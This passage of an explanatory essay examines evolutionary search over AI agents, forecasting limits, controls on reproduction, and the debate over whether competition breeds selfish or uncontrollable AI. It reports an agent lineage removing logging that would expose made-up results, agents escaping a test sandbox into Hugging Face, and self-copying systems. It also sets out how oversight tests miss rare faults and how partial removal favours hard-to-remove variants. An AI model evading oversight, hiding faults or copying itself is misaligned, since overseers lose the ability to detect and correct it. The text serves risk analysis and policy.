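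The model's generation counts are useful for comparing the mechanisms but can't serve as forecasts for a real search, because the model leaves out a good deal. It has no mutation, so new behaviour comes only from learning and search, and every variant moves toward the target. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, almost half the new agents couldn't edit code. The model's evaluator makes no random errors, whereas real searches often pick a lucky variant over a better one. Learning ability, the reach of a variant, the number of variants and the evaluator all stay fixed, so the agents never get better at improving themselves.

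Inherited learning can also pass on damage. *A digital DNA system favours the superiority of unidirectional inheritance* describes an experiment with music stored as DNA, in which changes to the performed piece could be written back into the stored score. Recording the music in a noisy room introduced errors, and volunteers chose the version they liked best in each of four rounds. The overall result, as the title indicates, is against Lamarckian inheritance. Lo and Zhao's λ cannot represent this problem, since whatever their agents pass on brings the next generation closer to the target.

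### Running the same evolution many times

New abilities are harder to forecast than shares. Researchers can find out how much new abilities depend on chance by starting many populations from the same point. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues did this in Avida for *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but do nothing else. Programs could get extra processor time by performing any of nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and marks the positions where they agree. Performing EQU multiplied a program's processor time by 32, while performing the easiest function doubled it.

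| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The 50 populations in the first row had the same ancestor and rules, and differed only in their random numbers. EQU evolved at least once whichever one or two simpler functions went unrewarded, so none of those functions was essential. It never evolved when no simpler functions were rewarded, although those populations produced more different programs on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million).

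The successful populations also evolved EQU in very different ways. It first appeared after between 51 and 721 changes to the genotype. In one lineage, the mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs had this mutation, and a forecaster would have expected their descendants to die out. But when Lenski and colleagues reversed the mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, it could no longer do so. Three of the 23 successful lineages depended on a harmful mutation in this way.

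Mutations that produced new abilities also changed other traits in ways that would have been hard to foresee. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU removed at least one simpler function, and in 13 it made the program copy itself less efficiently.

### Chance, history and restarting from the middle

Populations can also differ because of their starting points. *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (Wagenaar and Adami, 2004) separates these three influences by evolving several clones of each starting population. In a hypothetical example, two starting populations both score 40 in a new environment. Clones of the first end at 70 and 72, and clones of the second at 60 and 62. The average gain of 26 points is due to adaptation, the 10-point gap between the two groups to history, and the two-point gaps between clones to chance.

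They found that populations adapted quickly to new environments but that their history still affected their fitness. History mattered more when the new environment resembled the old one, and adaptation mattered more when it was very different. In both cases, the populations soon lost the ability to perform some computations. An agent's record on earlier tasks is therefore some guide to how its lineage will develop, especially on similar tasks, but the old skills may not last. According to *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017), even the way Avida's first self-copying program reproduces affects which new traits evolve later, probably because some programs can grow longer more easily than others.

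Researchers use replay experiments to find when an outcome became likely. They save a population at many points in its history, restart it from each point with new random numbers, and count how often the outcome occurs. Ferguson and Lalejini used this method on a search for programs that classify whole numbers as small, large or neither. Only three of 1,000 populations produced a perfect program within 200 generations, while 529 got stuck at a best score of 75%.

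They restarted the three successful populations 100 times from every generation up to the solution. In one, the chance of success jumped from 1% to 40% at generation 39, while the best score stayed at 75%. By generation 57, nearly every restart succeeded, but the original population didn't find its solution until generation 75. In another, the chance of success rose from 5% to 62% as the best score went from 75% to 76%. In the third, the best score climbed past 75% without any rise in the chance of success, which even fell substantially along the way. A single event near the end then made success likely and produced the perfect program.

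The best score was therefore a poor guide to what happened next. Replays are a much better guide, but they take longer than letting the original search finish, so they can only explain a result afterwards. They are also expensive. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main run cost about $22,000, so restarting it 100 times from the beginning would cost about $2.2 million.

### What can be forecast

| Quantity | What the forecast needs | How far it reaches |
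|---|---|---|
| Share of an existing trait | Offspring per type and the rate of copying errors | A few generations, or longer if these stay the same |
| Average score | The parents' lead, h² and the average effect of mutations | One or two generations, then new estimates |
| Shares of competing types | Who beats whom, and the current shares | Until a rare type may vanish by chance |
| How often a new ability evolves | Many complete runs of the same search | Other runs with the same set-up |
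| Which run evolves it, when and by what route | No known measurement is enough | Not at all |

Even a well-measured frequency is of little help in predicting a single run. At the 46% rate Lenski and colleagues found, ten more populations with all nine rewards would have a 99.8% chance of including at least one that evolves EQU, but the rate can't be used to predict which. For an ability as rare as Ferguson and Lalejini's perfect program, about 1,000 populations would be needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

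The same limits apply to unwanted abilities. If a dangerous ability fails to appear in 50 runs, it could still appear in almost 6% of future runs. That estimate becomes unreliable if the search starts rewarding different things. EQU evolved in none of 50 populations when simpler functions earned no reward, but in 23 of 50 when they did, although the reward for EQU was the same.

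## Keeping control of reproduction

Nobody can forecast when a search will produce an unwanted ability, so whoever runs one needs ways to stop such an ability from spreading once it has appeared. People can intervene at four points:

| Point of control | Typical measure | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may reproduce | A person or a separate program approves every parent | Descendants of an agent that somebody has recognised as harmful | Harm the agent does before then, and copies made outside the system |
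| What offspring inherit | Safety rules stay outside the genotype, or each generation starts without its parents' notes | Mutation of the protected parts, and the spread of habits stored in notes | Changes elsewhere that make the protected parts useless |
| What the search selects for | Agents that fail a safety test can't become parents | The spread of unwanted traits that the test detects | The spread of traits that it misses |
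| Where agents run | A sandbox, which limits what a program can reach | Damage to outside systems, and copying to other machines | Unwanted traits that evolve inside it |

Control over reproduction is the most direct, but it has to keep up with selection. A harmful variant that is also the top scorer grows about k-fold per generation while it is rare, where k is the tournament size. If a reviewer blocks a share c of its offspring, it stops spreading only if

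k(1 − c) < 1, or c > 1 − 1/k.

The reviewer has to block just over half of the offspring with two-agent tournaments and 86% with seven-agent tournaments. With seven agents, blocking 80% would still let the variant grow 1.4-fold per generation.

Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a self-improving system one part that it can't modify, which could evaluate the rest and halt it. This protects only that part, so an agent could inherit an intact rule against deleting files along with a new tool that deletes them without checking the rule.

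A sandbox doesn't affect what evolves inside it. Tierra's parasites evolved in a closed block of memory.

### Does competition make AI selfish?

A developer can use all four controls in a private search. It is less clear that anyone can in a market, where many companies build, copy and replace AI systems. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition there would favour selfish AI. By "selfish" he meant behaviour that helps an agent spread at the expense of others, with or without a conscious motive. His argument runs roughly as follows:

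1. Companies and armies will use many different agents, base new ones on old ones and copy some more than others. Lewontin's three conditions therefore hold.
2. Competition rewards whatever gets results, which pushes people to give agents more freedom and fewer limits. An agent with orders not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one with orders never to break it.
3. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour. The main exceptions are help for relatives and for partners who can return it.
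4. Humans are not relatives of AI systems and would have little to offer systems far more capable than themselves. The most successful agents will therefore tend to be selfish towards humans.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet breeders made many breeds gentle and obedient, partly by killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from reproducing. On this view, Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly but then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the parents.

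Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems have so far been fully domesticated, because people have decided what to build, release and withdraw. As Boudry and Friederich put it, GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

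A domesticated population can still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. In both cases, though, the danger comes from what the breeder wanted.

Boudry and Friederich offer two counterexamples to Hendrycks's second step, the one most concerned with markets. Flying and nuclear power both became much safer while companies competed, because passengers, regulators and courts punished unsafe designs. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is a harder case. Regulators know the few main ways a reactor can fail, but a general-purpose AI system could fail in many ways nobody has listed. Developers also understand little of what happens inside their systems. Plant breeders were in a similar position before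 modern genetics, and some of their potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

The aviation example depends on crashes being public and on investigators usually being able to find the cause. If an agent's bad habits harm someone other than its buyer, or harm nobody for years, customers have little reason to choose a different product. Competition can select for safety or against it, and the two historical cases are not enough to predict which it will do for AI.

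### Breeders, ecosystems and cognitive ability

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* (April 2026) between breeder scenarios, which correspond to domestication, and ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They warned that in ecosystem scenarios, selfish copying reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

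High intelligence isn't necessary for this. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the animals it infects without any intelligence. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that evolving robots could do serious harm with the intelligence of an animal, especially if many of them worked together.

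Boudry and Friederich also thought that AI systems reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger, but they and Müller and colleagues disagree about human breeders. Farmers selected cattle for milk and sugar beet for sugar, traits that don't help the animal or plant escape, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which humans rely on to stay in control of other species. Müller and colleagues therefore think that control could erode even while people are choosing the parents.

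In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answered that becoming more capable does not make a system want to escape. Programmers have selected chess programs for better play for decades, and the programs are no harder to control now than when they lost to grandmasters. The same journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, published a condensed version of his case as a commentary in July 2026, together with a reply.

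Selection for cognitive ability weakens control only if agents that score higher also tend to be harder to control, and if their offspring inherit both traits. This would be a correlated response to selection. The history of breeding doesn't show whether selection for ability weakens or strengthens control. Breeders made dogs more obedient, which plainly affects how easy they are to control. Chess programs are weak evidence too, because they can only choose moves, while an agent with a browser and a command line can act in many more ways.

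A better test is a search that rewards ability and measures something related to control. The workflow search that Shao and colleagues ran comes close, since it rewarded only programming skill and left the agent much less likely to refuse harmful requests. This supports the idea that selection for a skill can weaken control over behaviour. The researchers kept control over reproduction throughout, since they could have deleted the agent at any time. No experiment described in the exchange shows agents that breeders selected for ability going on to reproduce without permission.

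### What breeders can see

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues put more weight on the risk that behavioural tests miss rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged by behaviour for thousands of years, without knowing about genetics.

How much this matters depends on how often a fault shows. Suppose that 1% of agents have a fault that appears in one run in 1,000, and that the breeder tests each agent in 100 runs and rejects any that fail even once. The tests catch 9.5% of the faulty agents. With perfect copying, the faulty share falls from 1% to 0.91% in the next generation and is still 0.37% after ten generations. If the fault also raises the score enough to give faulty agents 11% more offspring, it spreads despite the tests.

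A breeder can miss a rare fault in a dog, and a developer can miss one in an agent. The dog can bite only a few people before its owner acts, but the agent can run in thousands of places at once, so a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs could appear many times on the first day. The long record of animal breeding is therefore reassuring about common faults but provides little evidence about rare ones with large consequences.

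Boudry's argument about deception is stronger. In biology, deception helps the deceiver's own genes to spread. He argues that a language model gains no such advantage from a false statement, because its future copies don't depend on whether anyone believes the statement. In his view, such output merely resembles deception, in the same way that a model's declaration of love resembles love.

This describes a finished model that a company has copied and deployed reasonably well, but it doesn't describe agents in an evolutionary search, where the score determines which agents have descendants. If a false report of success raises the score, agents that make such reports leave more offspring, and this requires no intention. For example, most of the robots that Mitri and colleagues evolved came to hide their food from competitors, even though the experimenters controlled their reproduction.

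Boudry had asked for evidence that deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations. The robot experiments come close to providing it, although hiding information is a mild form of deception. They also weaken the claim that selfish traits have no advantage under domestication. Boudry and Friederich mention Darwin's term for the problem, "unconscious selection", which means that breeders keep the animals they like best and change the breed in ways they never planned. People can therefore control who reproduces while poorly understanding what their choices favour. However, the robots did not evolve resistance to their experimenters, so the experiments are not evidence that a bred population would escape control.

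### Many breeders and shared preferences

Müller and colleagues also objected that domestication assumes central control. Anyone can download, copy and alter the weights of an open-weights model. A company may select for obedience, but a platform could then select for holding people's attention, and criminals could select for skill at attacks.

Boudry called this breeding with many breeders. Thousands of farmers and dog owners shaped crops and breeds without a central plan, and their different tastes produced different results. He argued that if AI's selectors also want different things, they are less likely to produce a single selfish type.

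That protects against traits on which the selectors disagree, but not against a trait that nearly all of them like. Most users would probably prefer an agent that asks for permission less often. If so, thousands of independent selectors would all favor that trait, even though none of them wanted less control over AI in general.

The reply of July 2026 also invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objected that the principle ignores what people lose by avoiding a technology, as he thinks happened with nuclear power and genetically modified crops. He allowed that a version restricted to catastrophes might be defensible. He supports his opponents' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides agree on the most important rule. They disagree about how urgent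 the ban is and how much danger remains while people still choose which agents reproduce.

### Why partial removal can backfire

The ban matters because a population outside human control may be hard to remove. Müller and colleagues compare the problem to antibiotic resistance, where a drug kills most bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry agrees.

A small invented example shows the mechanism. A thousand stray agents each make five copies and then stop. Defenders remove 90% of the copies, so each agent leaves an average of 0.5 survivors. One further agent is a variant whose copies the defenders catch only half the time, so it leaves 2.5. Without removal, both types would leave five copies each and the variant would remain one in about 1,000. With removal, the expected numbers are:

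| Generation | Ordinary agents | Variant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 2 | 250 | 6 | 256 |
| 4 | 63 | 39 | 102 |
| 6 | 16 | 244 | 260 |
| 8 | 4 | 1,526 | 1,530 |

By the eighth generation, nearly all the agents are of the type the defenders can't remove, even though the total number of agents fell by 90% over the first four generations and gave the defenders good reason to think they were winning.

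The institute's announcement calls for human control over reproduction that is "absolute and complete". Removal works with slightly less control than that, provided every type, including types that have yet to arise, leaves fewer than one survivor on average. Without the variant, the 1,000 ordinary agents would make about 10,000 copies in total before dying out. If one copy in a million is hard to remove, there is a 1% chance that such a copy ever appears. Acting early greatly reduces this chance, even when removal is imperfect. If the defenders start when there are only ten agents, the agents make about 100 copies in total and the chance is 0.01%.

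An estimate of one in a million may be far too low if agents don't have to wait for random errors. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how a language model might predict which functions it needs to survive, then find code for them and add it to itself. Bacteria similarly pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria.

The consequences of losing control of reproduction are also disputed. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He also points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But he and Friederich have noted that most computer viruses don't evolve, because they copy themselves without any source of variation. The history of computer viruses is therefore limited evidence about how an evolving population would behave.

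### Five properties and a record of descent

To show regulators which systems need controls, Rana and Singh proposed in July 2026 that developers add an "evolvability risk assessment" to their existing checks, covering five properties of the whole system around a model:

- whether it can copy itself or start new instances on its own
- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other changes persist and pass to later agents
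- whether anything produces variation, such as rewriting, further training or merging
- whether rewards, benchmarks, market success or mere survival favour some variants over others
- whether it can reach the outside world, for example through a browser, cloud computers or robots

Rana and Singh are worried about the combination of these properties, which could turn one system into a lineage. No single property is alarming. Nearly all commercial AI has the fourth, for example, because market success favours some products over others in every industry. Rana and Singh don't say how many of the properties are enough, or how strong each has to be.

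They also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records that cover system prompts, memories, tool libraries, adapters, merges, reward models and deployment settings. A list of each agent's parents would be much shorter but would leave gaps, since two agents with identical code can behave differently if one inherited its parent's notes. Even the full records could miss some inheritance, because a new model trained on an old agent's output may share no files with it.

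Agent variants should also be "signed and revocable". In a typical scheme, a developer uses a secret key to compute a signature from an agent's files, and a machine checks the signature before running the agent. Any later change to the files makes the check fail. To revoke a variant, the developer puts it on a list of agents that machines must refuse to run. Combined with a lineage record, revocation would let a developer withdraw a faulty agent and its descendants together.

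A signature is evidence of where an agent came from, but not that it is safe. It also works only on machines that check it, so it can't stop someone from running an open-weights model at home. Agents that write notes as they work are also hard to sign. If the signature covers the notes, every new note invalidates it, and if it leaves them out, the check can miss an inherited change.

Some of the other proposed conditions for release restrict where agents run. Agents should work in a sandbox and should not be able to acquire cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision. Developers should also log risky actions independently and plan shutdown tests, including tests under unfamiliar conditions. Because these are yes-or-no rules, they are easier to audit than the five properties.

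### The Darwin Gödel Machine as a test case

Müller and colleagues count the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own scaffolds, among the techniques that are "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario. Applying the five properties to it and to Tierra shows where the two differ:

| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine | Tierra |
|---|---|---|
| Copies itself | No, a fixed outside program picks the parents and starts each new agent | Yes, each program runs its own copying code |
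| Passes on changes | Yes, in prompts, tools and workflow | Yes, in its code |
| Produces variation | Yes, agents edit their own code | Yes, through random errors |
| Faces selection | Yes, from coding benchmarks that people chose | Yes, from competition for memory and processor time |
| Reaches the outside world | Very little, since agents run commands in a sandbox with limited network access | No |

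The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly evolves, but it is still a breeder scenario. An agent can write its successor's code, but it can't decide to have a successor, and it can't change the rule that determines which agents have one. People chose the benchmarks, set the time limits and could stop the run at any time. Boudry interpreted it in much the same way, and he is right about who controls reproduction.

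The archive is also an early example of a lineage record. Zhang and colleagues kept every code change and test result, so they could trace an agent's ancestry or go back to an earlier version. Many later improvements built on agent 24. If that agent had had a dangerous fault, revoking its whole lineage would have removed much of the run's progress, so a developer might be tempted to repair the descendants one by one instead.

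The system's designers kept control of reproduction, but it still evolved behavior they did not want. It removed the logging needed to detect made-up results, and the fault lay in what the search selected for.

Zhang and colleagues mention two possible future extensions that would loosen that control. One would let the system modify its own rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The other would let the tasks evolve along with the agents, so that people no longer set a fixed goal. With both, the Darwin Gödel Machine would be much more like Tierra, a contained ecosystem, and its safety would depend far more on the sandbox.

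### How near current systems are

An ecosystem scenario needs agents that copy themselves without permission, pass on changes, and differ in how well they copy themselves because of those changes. Current systems have some of these features separately.

Experiments suggest that some AI systems can already copy themselves without being explicitly told to. Müller and colleagues cite this as a step towards an ecosystem, but say it is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Copying need not lead to evolution, since exact copies have no inherited differences for selection to act on. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so useful variation would probably have to come from agents that edit their code, train further or pass on their notes.

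Systems that change themselves are becoming common. Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while it repairs software. Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its prompt, skills and memory during one long run and can also update its model. But they describe a single agent that changes over time, and selection needs several agents that differ. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* likewise argues that self-improvement could cause problems but is not replication.

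Readers who disagreed with Boudry pointed to a containment failure in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. This was a serious failure of control over where agents run, but it was not evolution, because the readers described no offspring with inherited changes.

Neither side of the exchange names a population that combines all these features in an open environment, and both describe the ecosystem scenario as something that hasn't happened yet. They differ on how long it might take. Boudry thinks natural selection in the wild could produce a drive for self-preservation only after millions of rounds. That estimate fits blind mutation better than changes written by a language model. Such changes more than doubled the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench score in 80 iterations. But people chose the benchmark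 and supplied the computers, so those gains are a poor guide to how fast agents would adapt without that help. Müller and colleagues give no date and advise caution about any estimate, including reassuring ones.

Most evolved agents so far are scaffolds around a model that a company runs on its own servers. Such an agent could copy its scaffold anywhere, but every copy would still have to send its requests to the company, which could stop the whole lineage at once by refusing them. Agents built on open weights don't depend on a company in this way, but they still need computers powerful enough to run the model. A ban on agents acquiring cloud computers without approval would therefore matter most for them.
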